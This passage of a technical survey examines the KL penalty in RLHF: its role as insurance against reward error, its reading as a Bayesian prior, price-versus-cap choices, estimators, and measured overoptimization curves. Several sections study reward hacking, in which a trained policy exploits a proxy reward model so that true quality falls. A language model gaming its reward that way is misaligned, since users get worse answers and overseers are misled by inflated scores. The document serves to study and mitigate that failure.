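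On this account, whether the designer should keep the penalty depends on λ, even when the reward is exact. If λ is zero, she should reduce β as far as she can. If moving away from the reference policy itself does damage, for instance by erasing skills the reward does not test, she should keep β at λ.

### Insurance against a wrong reward

A designer may also want to limit divergence because she does not trust the reward. Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, see keeping the model near its reference policy as a useful safeguard. But they object that it also suppresses valuable improvements and hides the question of what the model should be optimizing.

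A calculation separate from theirs makes the insurance exact. Let e(y) be the amount by which the proxy reward overstates the true value of an answer. Assume that the average of exp(e/β) over the reference policy's answers is no more than 1. Then for every policy π,

E[e(y)] ≤ β · KL(π‖π0)

where the average on the left is over answers drawn from π. (The proof treats π0·exp(e/β), rescaled to sum to 1, as a policy and uses the fact that the KL divergence of π from it cannot be negative.) The true expected value is therefore at least the proxy reward minus β·KL, which is the quantity RLHF maximizes. The penalty is the largest average overstatement that the designer could suffer.

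The guarantee depends on large errors being very rare among the reference policy's answers. For it to hold at β = 1, the reward model can overstate the reward by 5 on at most about one answer in 148. At β = 0.5, the limit falls to about one in 22,000. A designer who lowers β is therefore relying on the reward model to be more accurate.

The penalty limits the damage from scoring errors but doesn't detect them. If two answers have the same score and the same reference probability, training makes both more common by the same factor, even if one score is wrong. Raising β holds back the good answer as much as the bad one.

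Wang, Liu and Blanchet change the reward signal instead. For each prompt, they assume an adversary can alter the scores by a total of δ. They choose the policy with the smallest worst-case regret, where regret is the gap between the policy's value and that of the best policy under the same altered scores. The adversary does the most harm by raising the score of an answer that already scores high but that the policy rarely gives, so the chosen policy spreads probability over several high-scoring answers.

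The two methods fall back on different policies. In the political example, the formula gives the neutral answer 75% of the time at δ = 2 and 55% at δ = 10. As δ grows, the policy approaches an even split, regardless of the reference policy. A stronger KL penalty would instead return the neutral answer to its original 10%. The KL penalty is therefore a good safeguard only if the reference policy is safe.

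In the benchmark, the method reached a peak gold reward of 1.43 without a KL penalty in its objective. Proximal policy optimization reached 1.20, and group relative policy optimization, a variant that scores each answer against others to the same prompt, reached 1.27. A more pessimistic method, which judges a policy by its worst plausible value rather than its regret, reached 0.79. These are all peak rewards, so a designer would have to know when to stop training to get them.

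Wang, Liu and Blanchet also prove that expected value depends on the distribution of possible rewards only through their mean. A risk-neutral designer who could assign probabilities to all the reward model's errors would not need insurance, because she could replace each score with its expected true value and maximize that. But training changes which answers the model gives, so the reward model has to judge answers increasingly unlike those it learned from. The designer rarely knows how large its errors are on these answers.

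If the reward is exact, the KL penalty lowers utility without protecting against any error in the reward. With honest rewards and β = 1, the political user gets a utility of 1.23, whereas a model that always gave the neutral answer would provide 2. On the insurance view, the designer should drop the penalty and recover the other 0.77.

### The reference policy as a prior

Korbak and colleagues would keep the penalty even then. They treat the reference policy as a prior, exp(r/β) as the evidence and the optimal policy as the posterior that combines them. Training brings the model closer to this posterior. The designer gives up some reward compared with pure maximization, but on this view maximum reward is not the goal. The posterior's divergence from π0 only measures how much the evidence changed the prior.

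One of their examples is a ban on swearing. The target policy is the reference policy with every answer that contains a curse removed and the probabilities of the rest scaled up in proportion. If 1% of the original answers contained curses, the target is 0.01 nats from the reference policy. If half did, it is 0.69 nats away, but the larger divergence is no reason for the designer to tolerate some swearing.

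Korbak and colleagues observe that maximizing reward without a divergence term degrades the model's text. They also observe that generative distributional control, which minimizes a different divergence from a target and is not reinforcement learning, achieves results comparable to reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. They conclude that the KL-penalized method works because it minimizes a divergence. This is good evidence that a model needs a target distribution, but it does not show that the reference policy is the right prior.

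They predict that even with an exact reward, the designer will still want a range of answers. They concede that for a translation or a summary, the designer might reasonably want only the best one. But they argue that even then, a full distribution lets developers measure the model's uncertainty, and that the single most probable output is often poor.

In the Bayesian account, halving β has the same effect as counting the evidence twice, and Bayes' rule does not determine how many times to count a reward model's score. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their perspective offers limited guidance on settings such as β. They also say that it does not yet explain why expected reward rose roughly in proportion to the square root of KL divergence in experiments by Bai and colleagues in 2022. The variance formulas above produce this pattern for small movements, since a gain of Var(r)/β equals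 √(2·Var(r)·KL), but they do not explain why it should persist over a whole training run.

A more basic objection concerns the prior itself. In the political example, honest rewards produce a neutral answer 23% of the time. A Bayesian who accepts the prior and counts the evidence once should be satisfied with that. Wang and colleagues consider it a failure, because the model has inherited a bias that the user does not share. Which view is right depends on whether the reference policy's frequencies contain information the designer wants, and that cannot be settled mathematically. They probably do for grammar and fluency, where common patterns are usually correct. A political slant that comes from the training data is much harder to justify as a prior.

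Training on problems with checkable answers comes closest to using an exact reward. If developers can remove the KL penalty there without losing anything they value, its main use elsewhere is probably to protect against errors in the reward. If removing it damages skills outside the training problems, each nat of divergence harms the designer even when the scores are right. A model might also keep its skills but give nearly the same solution every time, which would be a loss only to a designer who wanted variety.

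## The KL coefficient as a price and as a budget

Whatever purpose the penalty serves, the designer has to decide how much divergence to allow. She can subtract β from the reward for each nat of divergence and let training determine the total. Or she can set a KL budget K and train the model to maximize reward within that limit. In theory, both methods lead to the same policies. In practice, they behave differently when the designer misjudges the reward, and real training runs don't follow either method exactly.

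### The reward frontier

The reward frontier V(K) is the highest expected proxy reward that any policy can reach with a KL divergence of at most K from the reference policy. At K = 0, it equals the reference policy's average reward. It never falls as K grows, because every policy allowed under a smaller K is still allowed under a larger one.

The frontier is also concave, which means that each extra nat adds no more reward than the one before. If a fair coin decides whether the best policy for a budget of 1 nat or the best policy for 3 nats answers, the expected reward is halfway between V(1) and V(3). The KL divergence of this mixture is at most 2 nats, because mixing two policies never produces more divergence than the average of their divergences. So V(2) is at least the average of V(1) and V(3).

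Now let the designer charge β per nat. Training then chooses the K that maximizes V(K) − β·K, and at the best K the slope of the frontier equals the charge:

V′(K) = β.

The KL coefficient β is the proxy reward gained from the last nat of KL divergence at the optimal K. This is because another nat would add more than β if K were smaller, and the last nat would have added less than β if K were larger.

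The previous section's growth rate for KL divergence gives the same result. As 1/β rises, KL divergence grows at the rate Var(r)/β and expected reward grows at the rate Var(r), so the ratio of reward growth to KL growth is β. In the first section's example, where answer A scores 1 and answer B scores 0, the model chooses A 73.1% of the time when β is 1. Raising that share by one percentage point adds 0.01 to the expected reward and about 0.01 nats to the KL divergence.

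To go from a budget to a price, recall that the highest value of the training objective is β·log Z. Every policy within the budget K therefore satisfies

E[r(y)] ≤ β·log Z + β·K.

Each value of β gives an upper limit on V(K), and the lowest of these limits is V(K) itself. The β that gives the lowest limit is the price that matches the budget, which economists call a shadow price.

The price and the budget are exactly equivalent if training can give each answer any probability and the budget is small enough to restrict the model. In the two-answer example, no policy's KL divergence from the reference exceeds 0.693 nats, so a budget of 2 nats restricts nothing and its shadow price is zero.

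A neural network has less freedom because, as Wang, Liu and Blanchet point out, the same parameters shape a language model's answers to many prompts. A network might be able to represent two policies but not the coin toss between them, and the frontier for such networks could then have a dent. A cap could hold the model at a point inside the dent, but no price would lead it there. The economist Martin Weitzman noted the same exception for planned economies in *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974), where some levels of output may have no price that supports them if the usual convexity assumptions fail.

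### Normally distributed rewards

Suppose the scores of the reference policy's answers to a prompt follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Multiplying a normal density by exp(r/β) moves its mean up by σ²/β and leaves its spread unchanged. This gives

gain in expected reward = σ²/β

KL(π‖π0) = σ²/(2β²)

V(K) = average reward under π0 + σ·√(2K).

The previous section used the first two formulas as approximations for weak incentives, but they hold exactly at any strength when rewards are normally distributed. The slope of V(K) is σ/√(2K), which equals β, as expected.

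Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive the same square root as a ceiling on true reward. They model the gold rewards of possible answers as independent normal draws and let a policy choose among them using preference data. They show that the gain cannot exceed K/t + tσ²/2 for any t > 0. This limit is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K). Their t corresponds to 1/β, so minimizing over t amounts to searching over prices to find the ceiling for a given budget.

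Under these formulas, halving β doubles the gain and quadruples the divergence. Doubling the reward also quadruples the divergence. A β that is 10% too low produces 23% too much divergence. β means little unless σ is known, since a β of 0.1 allows half a nat of divergence if σ is 0.1 and 50 nats if σ is 1.

We can also compare best-of-n with the frontier. When rewards are normally distributed, best-of-16 gains 1.77σ on average and uses 1.84 nats. The best policy at that divergence gains 1.92σ, so best-of-16 gets 92% of the possible gain. It falls short because it can make no answer more than 16 times as probable as the reference policy does, while the optimal policy makes an answer 3σ above the mean about 50 times as probable.

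The normal model becomes doubtful at large divergences. At 50 nats it predicts a gain of 10σ, but under a normal distribution only about one answer in 10²³ scores that high, so nobody could draw enough answers to check whether the scores still follow that distribution there.

### One price for many prompts

Training applies the same β to every prompt, but the spread of scores, σ, differs between prompts. With β = 1, the policy moves 0.5 nats from the reference on a prompt with σ = 1, for a gain of 1, and 4.5 nats on a prompt with σ = 3, for a gain of 9. The total gain is 10. If the designer instead allowed 2.5 nats on each prompt, the gains would be 2.24 and 6.71, or 8.9 in total.

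A single price does better because the last nat of divergence then adds the same reward on every prompt. Under equal shares, the last nat adds 0.45 on the first prompt and 1.34 on the second, so the designer could raise total reward by moving divergence from the first to the second. Weitzman describes the same advantage for an economy with many producers, where a single price automatically leads those with low costs to produce more and those with high costs to produce less.

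A cap on the average KL divergence over all prompts works like the market in pollution rights that J. H. Dales proposed and Weitzman discusses. In that market, the government fixes the total amount of pollution and a price divides it among firms. Under the cap, β is the price that divides the allowed divergence among prompts.

The allocation is efficient only in proxy reward. Suppose true quality has a standard deviation of 1 on both prompts, and the wider spread on the second comes from independent errors in the reward model. Only one-ninth of the variance in its scores then reflects quality, so only one-ninth of the proxy gain is real:

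| Division of 5 nats | Nats on the accurate prompt | Nats on the noisy prompt | Total gain in true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| One price (β = 1) | 0.5 | 4.5 | 2.00 |
| Equal shares | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.98 |
| Best for true quality | 4.5 | 0.5 | 3.33 |

With a single β, the noisy prompt gets nine times as much divergence as the accurate one, the reverse of the best allocation. Changing β changes the total divergence but not the proportions. The designer can correct the allocation by dividing the noisy prompt's scores by nine, which turns each score into the best estimate of true quality, and lowering β to 1/3. But she has to know which scores are noisy.

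### When a cap is safer than a price

Weitzman asked whether a planner should regulate an activity by setting a price or a quantity. The choice makes no difference if she knows all the costs and benefits, but it matters if she is unsure of the producer's costs and can't revise the price or quantity for some time.

Let s² be the variance of the planner's error about marginal cost. Let c be the rate at which marginal cost rises with output, and b the rate at which marginal benefit falls. Weitzman shows that, to a second-order approximation, a price is better than a quantity by

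s²·(c − b)/(2c²).

So the planner should use a price if c is larger than b and a quantity if b is larger. If marginal cost is nearly flat, a small error in the price leads to far too much output or far too little. If benefits change abruptly around some level of output, such as the amount of pollution that makes a river just unfit for swimming, she must not miss that level.

Weitzman was writing about pollution and industrial planning, and the application to RLHF is not his. Clean air in his analysis corresponds to closeness to the reference policy in RLHF. The cost of staying close is the reward forgone, and the benefit is the harm avoided. So c is the rate at which V′(K) falls, and b is the rate at which the harm from each further nat rises. A price is better if the returns to divergence diminish quickly and every nat does about the same harm, while a cap is better if harm rises sharply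 beyond some point.

For normally distributed rewards, the frontier's curvature c equals σ/(2K)^(3/2), where K is the KL divergence from the reference policy. With σ = 1, c falls from 1 at 0.5 nats to 0.03 at 5 nats. The frontier gets straighter as the model moves away from the reference policy, which strengthens the case for a KL cap in runs that allow a lot of divergence.

Suppose a designer expects σ to be 1 and plans for 2 nats of divergence. She can set β to 0.5 or cap the divergence at 2 nats. If σ is actually 2, the model moves 8 nats and gains 8 with β at 0.5, while with the cap it moves 2 nats and gains 4. If every nat does 0.5 worth of harm, the net gain is 4 with β at 0.5 and 3 with the cap. But if divergence is harmless up to 3 nats and each nat after that does 5 worth of harm, the net gain is −17 with β at 0.5 and 4 with the cap.

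Reward-model noise is another reason to cap KL. Weitzman finds that setting a quantity rather than a price becomes more attractive when marginal costs and marginal benefits tend to rise and fall together. Noise has this effect in RLHF because it widens the spread of scores, which makes the model move further at a given β, and also makes that movement less valuable.

A designer may also know in nats how far the policy can safely diverge. In the model of Aouad and colleagues, the useful KL budget grows with the logarithm of the number of comparisons used to train the reward model, so doubling a large dataset raises the budget by only about 0.7 nats. To convert that budget into a β, the designer would also need to know σ.

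A cap on average divergence still lets the model diverge more on one prompt if it diverges less on another. *Prices vs. Quantities vs. Tradable Quantities*, an extension of Weitzman's analysis, finds that fixed quotas can be more efficient than tradable ones if the regulated goods are not perfect substitutes. By analogy, a nat of divergence may do more damage on a medical question than on a poem, and separate caps would prevent low divergence on poems from making room for more on medical questions.

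Weitzman's comparison no longer applies if the planner can continually revise her instruction and producers respond at once. A designer who can measure the KL divergence during training and adjust β is fairly close to that situation.

### Controllers and constraints

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, made such adjustments automatic. They trained a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters to continue stories in a chosen style and to summarize text. Runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different KL divergences, which made them hard to compare. In some experiments the team therefore chose a target divergence and let a controller find β:

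e = (KL − target)/target, limited to the range from −0.2 to 0.2

new β = old β · (1 + 0.1·e).

The designer sets a target divergence as the budget, and the controller adjusts β toward that budget's shadow price. It raises β when the divergence is above the target, which pulls the model back toward the reference policy, and lowers β when the divergence is below the target. Each update changes β by at most 2%, so doubling it takes at least about 35 updates. The controller stops adjusting β only when the divergence reaches the target, which was 6 nats for vivid description and 10 nats for positive sentiment.

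Such a controller can react too late. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment* (2023), one experiment started β at 0.05, and the reward began to fall partway through training, when the model had moved so far from the reference policy that the growing penalty outweighed the reward. Without KL control, the same algorithm reached a higher reward at a much larger divergence. *Dynamic Multi-Reward Weighting for Multi-Style Controllable Generation* (2024) combined its controller with a cap, discarding every run that ended with a KL divergence above 20 nats, because in the researchers' experience larger values went with repetitive text that exploited the reward.

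Developers have since largely returned to a small, fixed β or dropped the penalty. Lambert notes that TRL, an open-source training library, deleted its adaptive controller in a rewrite.

Another approach limits the reward instead of the divergence. In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2024) train with several reward models, each of which covers one aspect of quality. Their method learns a weight for each reward model during training. These weights are Lagrange multipliers, the general form of a shadow price, and they are used to keep each score within the range where it is still a good proxy.

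*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) adapts the method to a single reward model. The researchers first trained without a KL penalty and compared the proxy reward with a gold reward to find the point where the proxy stopped being useful. They then trained again to reach the proxy reward at that point while keeping KL divergence low. They also changed how the multiplier is limited, because the original formula kept it high for too long after the model met the target.

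A price, a cap and a reward target can all select the same point on a known frontier. They respond differently if the spread of scores is not what the designer expected. Each rule below leads to 2 nats and a proxy gain of 2 when rewards are normal and σ is 1:

| Rule | Nats if σ is 2 | Proxy gain if σ is 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Price: β = 0.5 | 8 | 8 |
| Cap: K = 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Reward target: gain of 2 | 0.5 | 2 |

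The reward target is the most cautious of the three if the extra spread is noise, but it misses most of the available improvement if the spread reflects real differences in quality.

Constrained RLHF often adjusts the weights on other goals rather than the KL coefficient β. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) describes the standard method as keeping β fixed while alternating between improving the policy and adjusting these weights, called multipliers. A multiplier rises as long as the model misses the corresponding requirement.

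*Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* (2026) applies this idea to a choice between two candidate answers per prompt, with a KL coefficient of 0.3. The designer wants safe answers but requires an average helpfulness score of at least −0.647. On the training data, the reference policy scored −0.887 for helpfulness. The trained policy scored −0.648, just below the limit, and its safety score rose from −1.90 to −1.60. The effect of a small change in the helpfulness multiplier is inversely proportional to the KL coefficient, so a weaker KL penalty makes the policy more sensitive to this and any other multiplier.

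### The stated price and the effective price

The effective KL penalty during training may differ from the β set in the configuration file. Developers differ in how they estimate KL divergence from samples and in where they put the estimate. In *A Comedy of Estimators*, Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) compared the main options by training Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics problems with checkable answers.

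They tested two estimators of the KL divergence. K1 is the log-ratio, log(π/π0), taken for each token. K3 is x − 1 − log x, where x = π0/π. Both equal the KL divergence on average, but K3 is never negative and usually varies less. In the first section's example, where training raises A's share from 50% to 90%, K1 is 0.59 for A and −1.61 for B, while K3 is 0.14 for A and 2.39 for B. Weighted by the trained shares of 90% and 10%, both average 0.368 nats.

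A developer can subtract the KL estimate from the reward or add it to the loss, the quantity that training reduces by adjusting the model's parameters. Subtracting it from the reward makes answers with a high penalty less likely. If it is added to the loss, training adjusts the parameters to lower the estimate for the answers already drawn, without accounting for how the parameters also affect which answers the model draws.

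For K1 in the loss, the omission removes the penalty on average and leaves only noise, whatever the value of β. A small change in the parameters raises the log-probability of some answers and lowers that of others, and these changes cancel when averaged over the model's own answers, because the probabilities always add up to 1. Shah and colleagues saw unstable training in several runs with K1 in the loss. In the stable runs, performance was similar to training without a penalty.

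With K3 in the reward, training collapsed partly or completely at every β tested, from 0.05 to 1. K3 in the loss, a common choice with group relative policy optimization, was stable, but it penalizes the divergence averaged over the reference policy's tokens instead of the intended one, which is averaged over the trained model's tokens. K1 in the reward was stable and penalizes the intended quantity. At β = 0.05, it outperformed K3 in the loss on Qwen by an average of 6% on mathematics and 19% on science questions outside the training task. On Llama, the improvements were 16% on mathematics and 4% on the science questions.

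A separate calculation shows how much the choice can change the effective strength of the penalty. In this calculation, the two answers in the example are single tokens that score 1 and 0, and β is 0.1. Under the intended penalty, the best policy gives the worse answer about once in 22,000 replies. With K3 in the loss, it gives the worse answer 4.8% of the time. The intended penalty would produce that rate only at a β of about 0.33, more than three times the stated value. At β = 1, the two penalties produce nearly the same result.

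Clipping also changes the penalty. Developers sometimes limit each sampled log-ratio to a range from −τ to τ so that a few extreme samples do not destabilize training. Once an answer's log-ratio passes either limit, moving further does not increase the penalty on that answer. With τ = 5, an answer that has become 3,000 times as probable as under the reference policy incurs the same penalty as one that has become 148 times as probable.

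*Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (Tang, Chen and He, 2026) analyzes the trade-off in clipping the KL penalty when rewards lie between 0 and 1. Its bound on sampling error is proportional to 1 + 2βτ, where β is the KL coefficient and τ is the clipping threshold, so a smaller τ lowers this bound. But tighter clipping also makes the training objective differ from the stated one, and more samples do not remove this difference.

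### Runs that stop before the price binds

The equation V′(K) = β describes a run that has converged. Ziegler and colleagues measured how far a real run can fall short of the frontier, the best reward achievable at each divergence. For one task, they used a known reward, a classifier's estimate of how positive a text was. They estimated the frontier by drawing many continuations from the reference policy and weighting each by exp(r/β). After training on two million continuations, a model with 124 million parameters was still well below the frontier, though longer training closed most of the gap. They could not make the comparison at larger divergences because estimating the frontier would have taken too many samples.

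Training may also end long before the KL penalty would have stopped the policy from diverging further. Ziegler and colleagues scaled the reward to a variance of 1 and used a fixed β of 0.1 for summaries of news articles and 0.03 for summaries of Reddit posts. If rewards are normally distributed, these values would allow up to 50 and 556 nats of divergence, far more than the 6 to 10 nats the team targeted for its style tasks. With coefficients this small, the number of training steps and the learning rate may limit the divergence more than β does, which fits the finding by Gao and colleagues that a KL penalty acts much like early stopping. Lambert shows a run of about a million episodes with β set to zero, in which the KL divergence rose and then fluctuated without growing indefinitely.

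Published coefficients are therefore hard to compare. The open-source project open-instruct uses 0.05 in the loss, and Shah and colleagues used 0.005 when they trained on answers from slightly outdated copies of the model. Readers can't tell from either number how far a model moved unless the developer also reports the scale of the reward, the estimator and the run length. If the developer periodically resets the reference policy, the final KL divergence measures only the movement since the last reset.

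## Overoptimization curves and the best amount of divergence

To choose a KL budget or a coefficient β, a designer needs to know how gold reward changes as the model diverges from the reference policy. She cannot learn this from the proxy reward, so several teams have measured the gold reward directly.

### The first measurements

Gao and colleagues ran the original experiment in 2022, using the 6-billion-parameter gold model and the smaller proxies described in the first section. They trained a 1.2-billion-parameter GPT-3 policy against each proxy with proximal policy optimization, setting β to zero in all but one group of runs. They also applied best-of-n with the same proxies. With both methods, gold reward rose, peaked and then fell as the divergence grew.

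Two formulas describe the curves. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence, and let a and b be constants fitted separately for each method and proxy. The gain in gold reward over the reference policy is

best-of-n: d·(a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: d·(a − b·log d).

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000. They then used it to predict results up to n = 60,000, and the predictions held. They note that the formula for reinforcement learning probably fails close to the reference policy, where its slope is infinite.

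Setting each slope to zero gives the peaks. For best-of-n, the slope is a − 2b·d, so gold reward peaks at d = a/(2b). It falls back to the reference policy's level at d = a/b, which is twice the peak's distance and therefore 4 times its KL divergence. For reinforcement learning, the slope is a − b − b·log d, so gold reward peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1). It falls back to the reference policy's level at d = exp(a/b), which is 2.72 times the peak's distance and about 7.4 times its KL divergence.

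With a = 1 and b = 0.4, values chosen for illustration and not fitted to data, the reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = 4.48, or 20 nats, with a gain of 1.79. The gain falls to zero at 148 nats. With a = 1 and b = 0.25, the best-of-n curve peaks at 4 nats, which takes about 148 answers per reply, and the gain falls to zero at 16 nats, which would take 24 million. In this example, the computation required would stop a designer long before best-of-n did worse than no selection at all, but reinforcement learning has no such built-in limit.

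Both curves are fairly flat around the peak. Dividing each formula by its own maximum removes a and b, so these shares hold for any values of the constants:

| KL divergence, relative to the peak | Share of the peak gain, best-of-n | Share of the peak gain, reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 75% | 85% |
| One half | 91% | 95% |
| Equal | 100% | 100% |
| Double | 83% | 92% |
| Four times | 0% | 61% |

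This helps because the peak is hard to locate. If b in the illustration is 0.44 instead of 0.4, the best divergence falls from 20 nats to 13. If b is 0.36, it rises to 35. But a designer who aims for 20 nats loses only about 3% of the available gain in either case. Stopping below the best divergence by a given factor also loses less of the gain than exceeding it by the same factor.

All this assumes that gold reward has a single peak. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) offer a proof that the true reward has at most one turning point under best-of-n and similar methods. They state the theorem for any bounded true reward, which is too general. Suppose an answer is good if its proxy score is in the top 1% or between the 50th and 90th percentiles, and bad otherwise. Best-of-n then returns a good answer 41% of the time at n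 = 1, 63% at n = 4, 30% at n = 20 and nearly always at n = 1,000. The result does hold if average true quality rises and then falls as the proxy score increases, which is the usual picture of overoptimization. Without that assumption, a designer who sees gold reward drop cannot be sure it won't recover.

### Why gold reward falls

Gao and colleagues blame the fall in gold reward mainly on answers unlike those the reward model learned from. For example, if longer answers were better throughout the training data, the reward model may go on rewarding length past the point where it helps. They attribute most of b to failures of this kind. They conclude that random error does not explain the fall, because with independent, normally distributed noise, some fraction of each proxy gain is still real, as the previous section's noisy prompt illustrated. Even if that fraction were small, gold reward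 would never decline. The noise shows up as the difference between a and the faster growth of the proxy.

Larger reward models had a smaller b, while the same value of a fitted all the reinforcement-learning runs. A better reward model therefore raises the peak and moves it to a higher KL divergence. More comparisons also helped, though less regularly, and with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons even large reward models barely beat chance. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from training than the smaller one because it started from a higher level, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

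A judge's accuracy on a fixed test set is an imperfect guide to how high the peak will be. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained language models to write stories, using other language models as judges to pick the better of two. Some judges reasoned before giving a verdict, and others answered immediately. On pairs of human-written stories, the reasoning judges agreed more often with the gold judge, a fine-tuned model with 32 billion parameters. Yet in seven of eight matched comparisons, policies trained on the immediate verdicts reached a higher peak in the gold judge's ratings.

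A policy trained by a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge peaked at a gold rating of 803 and had fallen to 501 by step 460. An earlier version of this kind of judge trained policies better than the finished version, despite being less accurate (79% versus 82%). The gold judge was also an immediate judge, so some of its preference may come from its similarity to the other immediate judges. A different judge favored the immediate verdicts in only 42 of 80 pairs of stories, which is too close to half to show a clear preference.

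### The penalty as early stopping

In the experiments by Gao and colleagues, reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n, both to improve the gold reward and to overoptimize. Best-of-n searches close to the reference policy, and its divergence grows with the logarithm of n. In reinforcement learning, each step starts from the model that the last step produced, and without a penalty the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps.

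A policy can also change in ways unrelated to reward, which increases KL without raising reward, while a small, well-aimed change can alter behavior a great deal. Gao and colleagues therefore advise against using KL to compare how hard different algorithms have optimized. A budget of 4 nats that suits best-of-n is a poor guide to the right budget for a reinforcement-learning run. When they plotted gold reward against proxy reward instead, the two methods looked much more alike, although reinforcement learning reached a higher peak.

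They tested the KL penalty by training the 1.2-billion-parameter policy against a proxy of the same size with several values of β. At a given KL divergence, the runs with a penalty had a higher proxy reward than the run without one. The theory of the reward frontier predicts this, since the penalty steers training towards policies with more proxy reward per nat of divergence. But the penalty did not improve gold reward at a given divergence, which depended only on how far the policy had moved. The penalty made gold reward level off earlier, and stopping an unpenalized run at the same divergence would have given the same gold reward.

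If that result holds generally, β matters only through the K it leads to. Gao and colleagues warn that the result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters (settings, such as learning rate, that the developer chooses before training), and they mostly used the defaults. They also note that proximal policy optimization already implicitly penalizes moving away from a recent version of the policy, which slows drift from the original reference too. They did not know why this implicit penalty seemed to cause less overoptimization than the explicit one.

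A later experiment found an advantage for the explicit penalty. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trained Qwen2.5 models of three sizes on general instructions and stopped each run early on the basis of its win rate during training. GPT-4.1-Nano, which had also supplied the preference labels, compared the results with reference answers:

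| Parameters | Before reinforcement learning | No penalty | KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 12.8% | 12.8% | 16.9% |
| 1.5 billion | 20.6% | 21.7% | 27.6% |
| 3 billion | 26.3% | 44.2% | 52.8% |

Here, early stopping did not replace the penalty, possibly because of the algorithm. Ackermann and colleagues made only one update from each batch of answers, which reduces their method to a plain policy gradient without the implicit limit on policy changes in proximal policy optimization, so nothing restrained a run with no explicit penalty.

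The same team also found that gold reward depends on more than KL divergence. On a summarization task, they periodically replaced the reference policy with the current model. A 1-billion-parameter model trained this way won 78% of comparisons with the reference summaries, against 62% for the best fixed penalty, and no fixed β they tried matched its curve of gold score against divergence from the original model. They argue that reward models tend to be wrong at sharp peaks, where a slight change in the answer changes the score a lot, and that the resets lead training to flatter regions. Two policies equally far from the reference can therefore differ in how badly they exploit the reward model. The single curve that Gao and colleagues found describes one way of training, and a better algorithm can reach a higher gold reward at the same divergence.

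### The same pattern without a reward model

Direct preference optimization has no separate reward model to exploit. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested whether it overoptimizes anyway. They trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using seven values of β and three versions of the method with different loss functions. In place of gold reward, they used the models' win rate against the dataset's summaries, as judged by GPT-4.

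Under all three loss functions, win rates rose and then fell as the KL divergence increased. With a small β, most runs of the largest model did best within the first quarter of a single pass through the data and declined after that. The 1-billion-parameter model moved furthest from its reference policy at any given β and began to overoptimize almost immediately. The largest model was more robust, and under one loss function it showed little or no decline. Policy size had only a weak effect in the earlier experiment. It probably mattered more here because in direct preference optimization the policy also serves as the reward model, so a small policy also means a poor reward model.

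The formula for reinforcement learning fitted these win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic in KL. But the best-of-n formula, a quadratic in √KL, fitted about equally well. The data support a rise and fall in √KL but don't show which formula is right. The choice matters for extrapolation, because the curve returns to zero at 4 times the best divergence under the best-of-n formula and at 7.4 times under the reinforcement learning formula.

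Raychev and colleagues varied β in an online version of the method, which keeps drawing new answers from the current policy. They tried five values from 0.1 down to 0.002, and the smallest gave the highest gold rating. Going from the largest β to the smallest raised the peak rating from 357 to 1,122 and the recorded KL divergence from 0.06 to 0.89 nats. They had only smoothed records of the divergence and do not claim to have found an optimum. All their runs appear to lie on the rising part of the curve, where lowering β raises both proxy and gold reward. A small β therefore does not prove overoptimization, and a run with a low KL divergence may have stopped too soon.

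### How much divergence the data can support

The early experiments did not produce a rule that links the best divergence to the number of comparisons. Aouad and colleagues proposed one in September 2026. With M comparisons and a budget of K nats, they show that the best possible gain in gold reward is of the order of

σ·√(min(log M, K))

where σ is the standard deviation of gold reward among possible answers. Whichever of log M and K is smaller limits the gain.

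The model assumes that gold rewards are independent and normally distributed, and that each answer is relevant to a prompt with probability p. Given the results of the M comparisons, the policy picks one relevant answer. The first half of the proof, in the previous section, shows that the gain is at most σ√(2K) however much data there is.

The second half counts answers. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, of which on average at most 2pM are relevant to the prompt. The data contain no information about any other answer, so choosing one of those gains nothing on average. The policy can therefore do no better than pick the best of the relevant answers that someone has compared. The expected maximum of N independent normal draws exceeds their mean by at most σ√(2·log N). Allowing for the randomness in which answers are relevant, the limit on the gain is

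σ·√(2·log(1 + 2pM)).

To show that a policy can get close to this limit, they use the comparisons to rank about √(2M) answers, comparing every pair once. They then shift the policy toward the highest-ranked relevant answers as far as K allows. Since log √M is half of log M, the resulting gain is within a factor of about √2 of the limit once K and M are large. If the labels are noisy, ranking answers by their share of wins gives a gain of the same order.

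The practical rule is to let the budget K grow with log(pM). A smaller budget leaves part of the data's value unused, while a larger one allows divergence that the comparisons cannot direct towards better answers. Raising M from 600 to 300,000 justifies adding about 6.2 nats to K. If p were 1, the same increase in M would raise the ceiling on the gain by only 40%. The rule is more reliable for the budget's growth than for its level, because nobody can read p, which represents how well comparisons on one prompt carry over to others, off a dataset.

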